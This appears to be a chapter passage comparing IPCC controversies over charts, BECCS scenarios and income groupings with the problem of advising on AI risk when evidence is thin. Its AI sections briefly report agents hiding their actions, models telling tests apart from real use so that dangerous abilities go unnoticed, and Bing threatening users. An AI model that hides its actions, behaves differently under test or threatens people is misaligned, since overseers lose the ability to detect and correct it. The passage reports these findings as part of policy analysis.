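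## Can a map of options be neutral?

Governments that disagree will only use the same map of options if none of them suspects that it steers them toward a particular policy. Edenhofer and Kowarsch accept that values get into any map, so under their pragmatic-enlightened model researchers disclose those values. The IPCC's principles go further and require its reports to be neutral about policy. The IPCC has had to defend that neutrality in disputes over a coloured chart, a technology that barely existed and a way of sorting countries by income.

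### A chart that turns red

The 1992 climate convention commits governments to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but doesn't say how much warming is dangerous. In 2001 IPCC authors published a chart, which they nicknamed the "burning embers", to help governments decide. It has a column for each of five "reasons for concern", such as extreme weather. Temperature runs up the side, and the columns change from white through yellow to red as the risks become more severe or widespread.

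*The Colour of Risk* (Mahony and Hulme, 2012) reports interviews with 11 scientists who had worked on the chart. Few studies of the effects of warming existed when they drew it, so they had to use their own judgement, not a formula, to decide where each column changed colour. They considered starting the columns in green, as an earlier "traffic light" chart had done, but green would have implied that some warming was safe. They chose white because of the message they wanted to send, though it looks more neutral. They put the columns in the order that looked best.

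Government reviewers disagreed about whether this went too far. An American reviewer of the first version objected that it came close to prescribing policy by implying there was enough evidence to judge what level of warming is dangerous. Other reviewers thought the chart showed danger starting at too high a level of warming. In comments on the draft of the next report, published in 2007, an American reviewer found the chapter so full of value judgements that it verged on the "theological", while a German reviewer wanted it to deal more directly with the two-degree limit that politicians were beginning to discuss.

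One explanation is that countries have different traditions about where science ends and politics begins. But the complaints also matched the governments' policies. Germany and the rest of the EU already supported a two-degree limit, and the Bush administration had rejected the Kyoto Protocol. Mahony (2015), in *Climate change and the geographies of objectivity*, notes that people have used the chart to argue for and against the idea of a global threshold of danger.

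The 2007 report appeared without the chart. Stephen Schneider, who led the chapter, said that four countries dependent on fossil fuels had accepted the text but refused the updated chart as "too much of a judgment". They also had a procedural argument, because the authors had added the chart so late that it wasn't in the chapter. The researchers published the chart in a journal two years later.

For the following report, the authors proposed marking 1.5 and 2 degrees on the chart with dotted lines. When governments met to approve the summary, the UK, supported by Slovenia, proposed deleting all the lines so that the chart would look scientifically neutral.

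Deleting the lines would only have changed how the chart looked. The colours, which show the experts' judgement, would have stayed, and anyone can find two degrees on the scale. The lines were arguably the least judgemental part of the figure, because they marked numbers that governments were negotiating over. They could still mislead, because readers may assume that everything below a line is safe. Lines are also easy to misread. A 2009 conference report drew a "2°C guardrail" at about 1.4 degrees on the chart's scale, because the scale measured warming from 1990 and the target measured it from before industrialisation.

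Judgements can also come to look like measurements when other researchers reuse a chart. In 2004 Schneider and a colleague estimated the probability of dangerous warming, using the temperature at which each column turned red as a data point. The experts who coloured the columns had set those temperatures by judgement. Schneider and his colleague concluded that climate policy could reduce the probability from about 45 per cent to almost zero.

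### How a technology that models needed became a policy option

Bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) means growing plants, burning them for energy, capturing the carbon dioxide from the chimney and burying it. The plants take carbon dioxide out of the air as they grow, so the process can remove more than it emits. Michael Obersteiner, who helped propose it in 2001, meant it as a backstop in case the climate changed faster than expected. In Carbon Brief's *Timeline* of the technology, he complains that modellers "misused" the idea by putting it into ordinary scenarios. According to Chatham House (2020), the IPCC first named BECCS as an option in 2007 and warned that detailed analysis of it was scarce.

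The scenarios come mostly from integrated assessment models, which are computer models that combine the economy, energy, land use and the climate. Many of them calculate the cheapest way to keep warming within a given limit. *Scenarios* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, lists reasons critics give for why these models favour carbon removal: they represent new technology better than changes in how people live, they minimise cost, and they give future costs less weight than present ones.

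Discounting makes removing carbon later look cheap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that avoiding a tonne of emissions today costs £100 and removing a tonne from the air in 50 years will cost £300. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, £300 in 50 years counts as about £26 today. The cheapest plan is therefore to emit the tonne now and remove it later. Many scenarios include this on a vast scale, so carbon dioxide or temperature exceeds the limit for several decades before coming back down.

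*The politics of anticipation* (Beck and Mahony, 2018) traces how one such scenario became official. In 2007 the IPCC held an expert meeting to plan a small set of standard pathways for climate researchers worldwide. Each would be labelled by the extra heat trapped by 2100, in watts per square metre, and the experts had to choose between 2.9 and 2.6 for the lowest. The pathways were supposed to represent the published research, but only one modelling team had produced a 2.6 pathway, and it depended on an enormous expansion of BECCS.

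Malte Meinshausen, Bill Hare and others at the meeting argued that leaving out the 2.6 pathway would be "policy prescriptive", because scientists would not assess that future and politicians would not consider it. The IPCC agreed to consider it, although even the team that had produced it doubted that it was feasible. A committee checked its logic and calculations, and other modelling teams produced 2.6 pathways too, all centred on BECCS. The committee acknowledged that the assumptions about technology and institutions would be very hard to meet, but it recommended the pathway because the calculations were sound and reproducible.

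Meinshausen and Hare had a good argument. The IPCC had no neutral choice, because leaving out the pathway would have made a two-degree limit look impossible, while including it made the limit look achievable with a technology nobody had tried at that scale.

The pathway became important in the climate negotiations because it seemed to show that the world could still stay below two degrees. Beck and Mahony argue that it informed the Paris Agreement and made BECCS a serious policy option, an influence they describe as a "world-making" power. It also affected fairness, because if governments can count on removing carbon later, today's big emitters can cut less now and leave more of the work to future generations.

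It is hard to tell how much of this the IPCC caused. The EU was already asking modellers about low-emission futures, so politicians had helped shape the scenarios that later influenced them. We don't know what the negotiators in Paris would have agreed without the 2.6 pathway. The IPCC was also open about the doubts over BECCS. At the 2014 meeting in Berlin, Bolivia complained that the scenarios relied on risky technologies, and governments approved a statement that the technologies' availability and scale were uncertain, as Raman reports in *Contentious issues at the Berlin climate change meeting*.

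The warning matters less to readers who already want the technology. Drax, a company that generates electricity by burning wood, published *Evaluating global CDR uptake in modelled scenarios* in 2025. The paper acknowledges that scenarios vary widely in how much carbon they remove, but emphasises that BECCS plays a significant role in most of them. This is accurate, but it is also the finding a biomass company would most want ministers to remember. Ministers would get a different impression from Deprez et al.'s *Sustainability limits needed for CO2 removal*, which estimates that land can sustainably remove much less carbon than the technical potential in the IPCC's 2022 report.

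Beck and Oomen (2021), in *Imagining the corridor of climate mitigation*, accuse the IPCC of having been a "corridor maker" as well as a mapmaker. They argue that by agreeing on a limited set of pathways, it narrowed the discussion to futures that seemed technically feasible. Beck and Mahony add that the models rely on a carbon price to cut emissions, which marginalises changes in behaviour and society.

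This criticism could be right even if nobody deliberately favoured BECCS. Modellers can describe each path honestly and still produce a misleading map if their software can't represent the other paths. The criticism of the scenarios is well supported. It is less certain that governments would have followed the missing paths if the IPCC had included them, because eating less meat and flying less are unpopular.

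### Why a count of scenarios is not a probability

Statements such as "most scenarios use BECCS" sound like evidence that BECCS will probably be necessary. To see why they aren't, it helps to know how a scenario gets into the IPCC's database. The philosopher Francesco Nappo, in *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* (2026), describes the process for the latest report:

1. The IPCC invites research teams to submit scenarios. It doesn't limit how many a team can send.
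2. IPCC experts check that each scenario covers certain basic quantities, such as emissions and energy production, and roughly matches the historical record.
3. They adjust the scenarios so that they can compare them, and fill in missing data.
4. They estimate the warming that each scenario would cause and sort the scenarios by temperature.

The IPCC used to commission its own scenarios, but participants at a 2005 workshop saw a potential conflict of interest in "both creating and assessing" them. For its latest report, teams submitted more than 2,000 global scenarios, and nearly 1,700 passed vetting. The IPCC now says it is neutral about the assumptions behind the scenarios.

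A collection of scenarios isn't necessarily balanced just because the assessors didn't select them. Suppose ten teams submit a total of 100 scenarios. One team sends 55, all of which use BECCS, and the other nine send five each, none of which do. A report could truthfully say that 55 per cent of the scenarios use BECCS, even though nine of the ten teams didn't use it.

Counting teams instead of scenarios wouldn't solve the problem, because the models share ancestors and assumptions. Failed attempts are also missing. If a model can't reach a strict target under pessimistic assumptions, it produces no scenario, so the scenarios that meet the strictest targets tend to have optimistic assumptions. Nappo concludes that neither the average scenario nor the range containing the middle half of scenarios can be interpreted as a probability.

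About 90 per cent of the scenarios in the latest report start from the same "middle-of-the-road" story of how the world will develop. Most have a population of around 9 billion in 2100, while the UN's central projection in 2019 was nearly 11 billion. A government that expects regional conflict or faster population growth will find few scenarios that fit its expectations. A strategy that needs close international cooperation might look cheap in most of the scenarios and still fail in the world this government expects.

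The database can still support some conclusions. No scenario that keeps warming to 1.5 degrees has emissions peaking after 2025. This is informative because many teams explored what would happen if governments delayed cutting emissions, and none found a later peak that worked. A finding that no scenario does something is stronger evidence than a finding that most do, because adding 50 more scenarios from one team could easily change a majority. Even so, it only rules out what the models can represent.

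The IPCC also decides which common features of the scenarios it reviews deserve attention. It reported that most scenarios that meet the Paris goals need carbon capture and storage, which suggests that governments should invest in it. Carbon prices are very common in the scenarios too, but the IPCC treated them as a stand-in for whatever mix of policies works best. Both readings are reasonable, but nothing in the scenario database determines that carbon capture should be treated as a finding about the world and carbon prices as a modelling convenience.

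Part of the bias comes from who does the modelling. *Past peak prominence* (Gusheva, Pfenninger and Lilliestam, 2024) analysed all 33,585 references in the IPCC's six reports on limiting climate change. In the 2014 report, modellers made up about 70 per cent of the 30 most cited researchers. On average, about a dozen people, mostly men at Western institutions, wrote or co-wrote more than half of the modelling research in each report. Over the last four reports, about 14 per cent of chapters relied heavily on this research, but they received 29 per cent of the citations in the summaries for policymakers.

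These numbers don't prove that the summaries are biased, since a global summary naturally draws on global models. The modellers' influence also seems to be declining. Their work supplied more than a tenth of the references in over 60 per cent of the chapters in 2014, but in only 20 per cent in 2022. But Gusheva and colleagues suggest another reason why modelling is well represented in the summaries: governments may find it easier to approve because it rarely singles out a country.

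### Sorting countries by income

In Berlin in April 2014, the draft summary did single out groups of countries, by showing how emissions had grown since 1970 in each of the World Bank's four income groups. Emissions from high-income countries had begun to level off in the previous decade, while those from upper-middle-income countries, such as China, had grown rapidly. Governments were due to agree on a new climate treaty in Paris the following year, and these figures suggested that countries outside the old industrial world would have to do more.

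China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and many other developing countries objected, according to Raman. They feared the income groups would divide them in negotiations under a convention that distinguished mainly between developed and developing countries. They also criticised the method for keeping each country in the same income group for all 40 years.

The method of assigning countries to income groups affects how much emissions growth each group shows. Suppose a country's emissions rise from 1 billion tonnes in 1970 to 5 billion in 2010, and it moves from the low-income to the upper-middle-income group in 2000, when it emits 4 billion. Counting it in its final group throughout assigns all 4 billion tonnes of growth to the upper-middle-income group. That group will then tend to show fast emissions growth partly because it consists of countries whose economies grew fast. Moving the country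 between groups in 2000 adds 4 billion tonnes to the upper-middle-income group in a single year, purely through reclassification. Grouping it with all other developing countries avoids both problems, but hides how different it is from countries that emit almost nothing.

The EU, the United States, Japan and other rich countries defended the figures as "sound science". Some of them also called the figures a "weapon" for the negotiations, according to Raman, who writes for a network that campaigns for developing countries. The philosopher John Broome, one of the IPCC authors, was there when attempts at compromise failed after four in the morning, following five days of argument. In an account reported by Climate Home News in *Saudis accused of deleting part of UN climate science report*, he writes that Saudi Arabia got its way over the references to income groups because the summary needed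 consensus. Governments deleted the figures and the cross-references to them from the summary, but the figures stayed in the full report.

The authors' anger reached the journal *Science* that July. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist and one of the report's authors, had already complained on his blog that governments treated any text against their negotiating interests as unacceptable. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary* (Pidcock, 2014) describes the exchange that followed there.

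David Victor and two co-authors argued that a few countries could block findings that many scientists considered robust. Victor told National Geographic (2014) that he saw no way to fix this, because bodies that need consensus are very bad at politically difficult topics. He advised the public to look more to national governments and national assessments.

Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014), in *Political implications of data presentation*, opposed shielding scientists from governments. They thought this would make the summary less relevant, and that government approval is what distinguishes IPCC reports from other technical reports. They wanted scientists and governments to talk more, and earlier.

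Edenhofer, who co-chaired the Berlin session, and his colleague Jan Minx defended the summary as scientifically sound and argued for the mapmaker's role. In PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), Edenhofer says the authors tried to be explicit about their assumptions and that "this enlightened approach came under attack in Berlin".

The figures were accurate but not neutral, because any way of grouping the countries would have helped some of them in the negotiations. Deleting the figures wasn't neutral either, since it suited the governments whose emissions were growing fastest. Categories can favour a policy even when nobody has mentioned one. Critics of the UN AI Panel make a similar point when they say that its definition of AI leaves out the people responsible for it.

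### How much bias the defenders can remove

Supporters of options mapping usually reply that researchers should choose the paths together with the people affected. Farmers, for example, could have asked early on whose land would grow the fuel for BECCS. Beck and Mahony recommend methods such as multi-criteria mapping, in which participants score the options by their own criteria, so the result shows where they disagree and why.

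But policymakers' interest in a low-emission pathway helped to bring BECCS into the standard set. Consultation tends to favour those who are consulted, and governments and well-funded organisations find it easiest to attend. Consultation would also have done little about the income groups, since the governments concerned were already taking part. Talking earlier, as Dubash and colleagues suggest, might at least have let the authors present the emissions by income, by region and per person. A government that disliked one of these figures might have accepted it next to another that it preferred, though it could also have vetoed the whole set.

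Showing the value judgements works best when there are few of them. Authors can write down why each column of the burning embers diagram turns red where it does, and which experts disagreed. Zommers et al. (2020) argue for more transparent assessments of this kind in *Burning embers*. A reader who thinks the authors were too cautious can then move the colours. In a model with thousands of assumptions, only specialists can do anything similar, though authors could still show how changing the discount rate affects BECCS.

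Assumptions also tend to get lost when other people use the results. *Scenarios* reports that the IPCC published six scenarios in the 1990s and recommended using all of them, but many researchers used just one as their baseline. Being open about values therefore protects careful readers much better than it protects a minister who sees one chart in a briefing. Authors can help by putting the main assumption in the same sentence or figure as the result, for example "scenarios that discount future costs at 5 per cent rely heavily on BECCS".

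The corridor criticism is about missing paths, so including paths that drop the models' usual assumptions does the most to answer it. Researchers have begun to model economies that don't grow, for example. But few teams work on such paths, and teams that don't use the standard models struggle to supply all the data that the IPCC's database requires. Estimates for no-growth economies may also be less reliable, because no modern country has deliberately stopped growing and stayed that way for decades. Some governments would probably call even including such a path political.

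The IPCC could fill some gaps by taking more control. Nappo discusses a proposal by former IPCC authors for a new body to organise coordinated modelling projects, which could ensure that the scenarios cover more possible futures. But that body would have to decide which questions matter, and governments could accuse it of taking sides. Another proposal is to open the database to researchers while the IPCC is still assembling it, to show them what is missing. Teams might then adjust their scenarios to match or outnumber each other's, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

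A few well-chosen paths can correct more of the bias than hundreds of extra scenarios. The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 degrees presented four illustrative pathways, one of which has much lower energy use and no BECCS. That pathway depends on large changes in how people live, which readers may well find unlikely. But it shows that relying on BECCS is a choice, which readers could not learn from the percentage of scenarios that include it.

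## What changes when the evidence is thin

When climate scientists argued over coloured charts and scenarios, they had decades of measurements to work with. AI assessors often have to write before anyone has taken measurements. Evidence is thin when it is too sparse, too indirect or too quickly out of date for experts to agree on how likely a harm is or how well a remedy would work. Evidence on the most serious AI risks tends to have all three problems.

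Both editions of the *International AI Safety Report* call the choice between acting early and waiting for stronger evidence the "evidence dilemma". According to the first edition (2025), a government that acts ahead of the evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. A government that waits may be unprepared, or may no longer be able to prevent the harm if AI abilities suddenly jump. The second edition (Bengio et al.) adds that an ineffective early measure can become entrenched, so acting too soon can also be a lasting mistake.

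The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". Testing AI systems better and monitoring them after release would shorten the wait for evidence, but a minister still has to decide what to do in the meantime.

### How fast the evidence ages

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks the systems can do. Its researchers estimate how long a skilled person needs for each task, mostly in software, and then find the length at which a given system succeeds half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

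At that rate, the length of tasks that agents can handle doubles every 3.6 months and grows about tenfold in a year. If an annual report describes agents that can manage two-hour tasks, agents would be managing 20-hour tasks by the time the next report comes out. Even during the three months of outside testing in the invented case, the length of tasks the leading agents can handle would grow by a factor of 1.8.

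The UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026 estimated that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, a three- to eightfold increase each year. The panel wrote that if this continued, agents would soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. By November, METR estimated that the best public models could complete tasks that take people up to 27 hours, more than three working days. Part of the forecast had therefore come true before the panel published its first full annual report.

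A system that can do tasks ten times as long isn't necessarily ten times as capable. Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. He found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes, so AI systems progressed from three-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to five-hour tasks.

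The growth rate seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. The task lengths were much less certain, since one plausible kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 10 per cent error either way would put yearly growth between about eight and thirteen times, which is still very fast for a report published once a year.

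Some findings become outdated much faster than others. If trials find that agents sometimes hide their actions, that remains evidence that such behaviour is possible, even after newer agents replace those tested. But a finding that agents can't yet carry out a certain kind of cyberattack may stop being true within months. Panels that reassure governments about what AI can't do therefore need to date those assurances and recheck them soon.

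### The probability at which acting pays

Thin evidence doesn't always prevent a panel from giving useful advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety measure for AI agents costs 10 billion pounds and would prevent a harm costing 200 billion. If the probability of the harm is p, the expected cost of waiting is 200p billion, so acting is cheaper on average when p is above 10/200, or 5 per cent.

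More generally, the break-even probability is C/(E × L), where C is the cost of the measure, L is the loss from the harm and E is the share of that loss that the measure prevents. If the measure prevents only half of the loss, the break-even probability doubles to 10 per cent. Uncertainty about how well the measure works can therefore matter as much as uncertainty about the harm itself.

Now suppose that experts' estimates of the probability range from 8 to 40 per cent. Every estimate is above 5 per cent, so acting has the lower expected cost whichever expert is right. A panel could tell governments this without settling the scientific dispute. The conclusion would still depend on the 10 and the 200, which involve judgements about whose losses count and how much.

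If the estimates range from 1 to 30 per cent, the better choice depends on which estimate the government accepts. At 1 per cent, waiting costs 2 on average and acting costs 10, so the government should wait. At 30 per cent, waiting costs 60, so it should act. The panel can't recommend either without a further rule for handling the disagreement.

The obvious rule is to average the experts' estimates, which requires choosing between the median and the mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, with the mean raised by some very high figures. If the invented measure were meant to prevent this harm, the median would be exactly at the threshold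 and the mean well above it, so the choice of average would decide the policy.

Another approach is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds so that they can move closer to agreement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports one in which, in late 2025, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current practice continued. They judged that only five would stay above 10 per cent if companies and governments took pragmatic precautions.

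These figures look like a case where the whole range lies above the threshold, but they are a group's judgements, and its members may still disagree widely. The study also counted both a million deaths and a financial loss of more than 100 billion dollars as catastrophes. Hurricane Katrina cost about that much, and a government would probably pay far more to prevent a million deaths than to prevent such a loss.

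Language models agree with one another about existential risk from AI more than people do. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the models' answers average about 10 per cent, while human experts don't converge on any figure. But the models learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence that 10 per cent is right.

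### Two rules that disagree

One way to decide without a probability is to compare regrets. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have been, given what happened. If the harm comes, acting costs a government 10 and waiting costs it 200, so the regret of waiting is 190. If no harm comes, the regret of acting is the 10 the government spent.

| Regret, in billions | The harm was coming | No harm was coming |
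|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0 | 10 |
| Wait | 190 | 0 |

A government that wants to minimise its maximum regret will act, because its regret is then at most 10, compared with 190 if it waits. At a probability of 1 per cent, minimising expected loss instead favours waiting. Both calculations are correct. Minimising expected loss suits a government that trusts the 1 per cent estimate and faces many such decisions, since the losses average out. Minimising maximum regret suits one that doesn't trust any of the probabilities and couldn't recover from the loss.

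The smallest maximum regret rule has a serious weakness because it ignores probability. It would favor the measure even if the chance of harm were one in a million. The result also depends on which outcomes people include. If a critic adds the possibility that the measure would block a medical discovery worth 300 billion, the largest regret from acting rises to 310 billion, and the rule favors waiting.

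A panel that applies either rule makes a value judgement about how much risk people should accept. It can avoid choosing between them by publishing the break-even probability and the table of regrets, and explaining which action each view of risk supports. That is more useful to a minister than a statement that experts disagree.

### What cautious panels leave out

The IPCC's preference for highly certain findings affected its 2007 report, which projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out any future increase in how fast ice flows from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, because scientists didn't understand the process well enough to model it. The report acknowledged this and added that faster ice flow could raise the upper figures by 10 to 20 centimetres.

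The 2001 report had given an upper figure of 88 centimetres. A reader comparing only the headline numbers would have concluded that the danger had shrunk, though part of the drop came from a change in how the figure was calculated. Oppenheimer, O'Neill, Webster and Agrawala argued in *Science* in 2007 that the search for consensus had served governments badly.

In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Brysse and colleagues compared several IPCC projections with what happened later and found that scientists had underestimated the changes more often than they had exaggerated them. They attributed this to professional habits such as restraint and scepticism, which make scientists more wary of dramatic claims than of dull ones. The pattern is plausible but has exceptions, such as the IPCC's date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers, which was much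 too early.

By 2021 the IPCC had found a better way to report uncertainty about ice sheets. It gave a likely range for sea-level rise by 2100, reaching about one metre if emissions were very high. It then stated separately, with low confidence, that nobody could rule out a rise approaching two metres, because of deep uncertainty about the ice sheets. Governments approved that statement, which contains no recommendation and no probability. A coastal engineer can still use it to check whether a plan would cope with a rise of nearly two metres.

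Summaries of AI risk need similar care. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) scored studies on how well their tests measured what they were meant to and whether the results would hold outside the laboratory. It found only weak support for loss-of-control scenarios, but it attributed this to immature tests and expressly did not conclude that the risk is low. A summary that reported only the weak support would mislead a minister as badly as the 59 centimetres could mislead a port planner.

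### Planning without a probability

The IPCC calls uncertainty deep when experts or the people affected don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. All of these apply to the loss of control over AI. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), written mostly by researchers who have worked on IPCC reports, describes a family of methods for such cases. They reverse the usual order of predicting the future and then choosing the best policy for it:

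1. Analysts start with a proposed plan.
2. They test the plan against many possible futures, usually with a computer model, without deciding which is likeliest.
3. They look for the conditions in which the plan fails badly.
4. They change the plan so that it copes with more of these conditions, or choose warning signs that would tell the government to switch to another plan.

The United States Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used a method of this kind to find ways to make the Colorado River basin less vulnerable to water shortages. The Dutch government uses one to plan for floods and freshwater supply, and Costa Rica used one to examine its climate pledge. People who disagree about the future can sometimes agree on a plan that works tolerably in every future they have in mind, which is easier than agreeing on the science first.

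These methods work less well for AI than for rivers. Engineers can simulate a flood because they understand how water moves, but nobody has a comparable model of how people might lose control of AI agents. Analysts also choose which futures to test, so they can leave out an important one, as climate modellers did.

The idea of warning signs has already spread to AI. The first Safety Report described frameworks in which new evidence of a risk triggers particular safeguards. Such triggers are hard to set because AI is progressing so quickly. Suppose a regulator worries about agents that can work alone for 100 hours. At METR's rate, a trigger at 50 hours would give it only 3.6 months' warning. To get a year's warning, it would have to set the trigger at 10 hours, when most people would still see no reason for concern.

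The regulator would also have to trust the measurements. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. The UN panel adds that AI developers set their own risk thresholds, without standard tests or outside checks. Dutch planners, by contrast, can use their own gauges to track the sea rising a few millimetres a year.

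### Strong advice on weak evidence

The World Health Organization (WHO) regularly tells governments and doctors what to do when the evidence is weak. Many of its guideline panels use a system called GRADE, which rates the certainty of the evidence from high to very low and separately rates how firmly the panel recommends the action, as either strong or conditional.

In a 2014 paper in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*, Alexander and colleagues examined 43 WHO guidelines from 2007 to 2012. Of the 289 strong recommendations in these guidelines, 160 (55 per cent) rested on evidence of low or very low certainty.

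A strong recommendation based on weak evidence can be reasonable. In 2007 the WHO strongly recommended the drug oseltamivir for people with H5N1 bird flu, on very low-quality evidence. More than half of the known patients had died and the drug was fairly safe, so even a modest chance that it worked justified giving it. The same reasoning applies in the break-even example, where a small cost and a large possible loss make the threshold low. GRADE's guidance allows strong recommendations on weak evidence in a few situations, including some where patients are likely to die without treatment.

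But Alexander's group later found that many of the WHO's strong recommendations on weak evidence didn't fit this guidance. A strong recommendation can also entrench an ineffective treatment, because doctors may think it wrong to withhold the treatment from a comparison group, which makes it harder to find out whether it works.

The WHO's members expect it to give advice, and almost everyone wants the patient to survive. AI panels lack these advantages, but one without a mandate to recommend could still follow the WHO in describing the certainty of the evidence separately from the reasons to act. It might write that the evidence for a testing method is very uncertain, but that the method costs little and guards against irreversible harm, so that readers don't mistake weak evidence for a weak case for acting.

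### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, a bill meant to make the developers of the most powerful AI models guard against catastrophic harm. That month, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) argued that evidence of AI risks should meet a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. It warned that laws based on a poor understanding of the risks could do more harm than good.

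The 17 researchers also wanted governments to study the marginal risk of AI, the danger it adds beyond what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. They proposed a blueprint that would match possible conditions, such as a particular dangerous ability, to policy responses. People who disagree about whether a condition will arise could still agree on what to do if it did. Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

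Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard of evidence can prevent governments from ever getting that evidence. Companies hold much of it. When Microsoft's chatbot Bing threatened users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on how it had happened. Companies also do much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference.

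They also argue that a clean record can be very weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986. Even if each flight had had a 28 per cent chance of disaster, nine safe flights in a row would happen about one time in 20. Companies test AI systems far more often than NASA flew shuttles, but each new model is in some respects a new system, so earlier test results may not fully apply to it.

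Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence on AI with the campaigns that tobacco and fossil fuel companies ran to delay regulation. They criticise the 2024 statement because five of its 17 signatories had company affiliations that it didn't list. The group behind the statement added a general note about unlisted affiliations in October 2024 and disclosed such ties in a later article.

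The tobacco comparison is weaker than it looks because the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer was already strong by 1965, when a doctor testified that Congress should wait for better proof. The industry understated that evidence, whereas the evidence on losing control of AI is thin. A company's interest in delay doesn't make every argument for delay wrong, but it gives governments a reason not to let companies decide what evidence anyone gets to see.

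In their reply, Casper and colleagues draw a useful distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI systems, for example by banning some uses. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by making them register large models, assess risks, report incidents or protect whistleblowers. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they see it as a reason to adopt process regulation immediately, because it would help governments learn more. In February 2025 they listed 15 process measures and found that the EU had at least partly adopted all but one, while the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute.

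The break-even example changes if the government has a third option, a test that costs 2 and reveals, in time to act, whether the harm is coming. The test's expected cost is 2 + 10p, since the government pays the 10 only if the test finds danger. That is cheaper than acting at once unless the probability is above 80 per cent, and cheaper than waiting unless it is below about 1 per cent. Nearly everyone whose estimate is between 1 and 30 per cent should now choose the test, so their dispute about the probability hardly affects the decision.

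This works only if the test is reliable. If it misses half of the dangerous cases, as the outside testers did in the invented trials, and the government relies on it anyway, the expected cost rises to 2 + 105p. Testing is then the best choice only when p is between about 2 and 8 per cent. Somebody who puts p at 30 per cent would want the government to act at once. Process regulation therefore narrows the disagreement without removing it, and better tests narrow it more.

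The two camps have moved closer since 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned and Bommasani helped to write, interprets evidence broadly because the science of testing AI is immature, and recommends policies that generate more evidence. In 2025 Bommasani and many of his earlier co-signatories urged governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure and protect outside researchers. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* reports that the group also wants governments to help scientists reach a consensus, which it expects to be difficult.

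Bommasani and Casper both belong to the writing group of the 2026 Safety Report. This may help explain why the report describes the evidence dilemma so carefully and doesn't say which side is worse.

### Precaution and its critics

Some people think the gravest risks justify acting even before anyone can estimate them. The best-known form of this idea is the precautionary principle. Governments endorsed a mild version at the 1992 Rio summit, declaring that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The UN AI Panel's September brief on loss of control takes a similar position but doesn't name a measure.

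Nassim Taleb and colleagues defended a stronger version of the precautionary principle in 2014 for risks of ruin, meaning harm so large that there is no recovery. Ordinary losses average out over many decisions, but later gains can't make up for ruin. Small risks of ruin also add up, so a 1 per cent risk each year becomes a 63 per cent chance over a century. On this view, people shouldn't weigh such a risk against ordinary benefits at all.

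Critics reply that the strong version can forbid everything. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that regulation carries risks too, so a principle that rules out every risky course also rules out regulation. The invented medical discovery in the table of regrets illustrates the same problem. The mild version avoids this objection by requiring measures to be cost-effective, but governments still need some idea of costs and probabilities to apply it.

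The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the probabilities themselves. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), which Casper and colleagues quote, they argue that estimating the risk from artificial general intelligence is not meaningful, because there is no past data to calibrate the estimates. They think governments shouldn't act on such numbers.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can check these estimates the way forecasters check weather forecasts. But a government has to act or wait even if it refuses to estimate the probability. In the invented example, a government that cares only about expected costs and decides to wait is behaving as if the probability were below 5 per cent, whether or not it has made an estimate. Their later essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) has a better answer, which is to make society more resilient. Better cybersecurity and well-prepared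 hospitals would help against many threats, whatever the probability that AI causes any of them.

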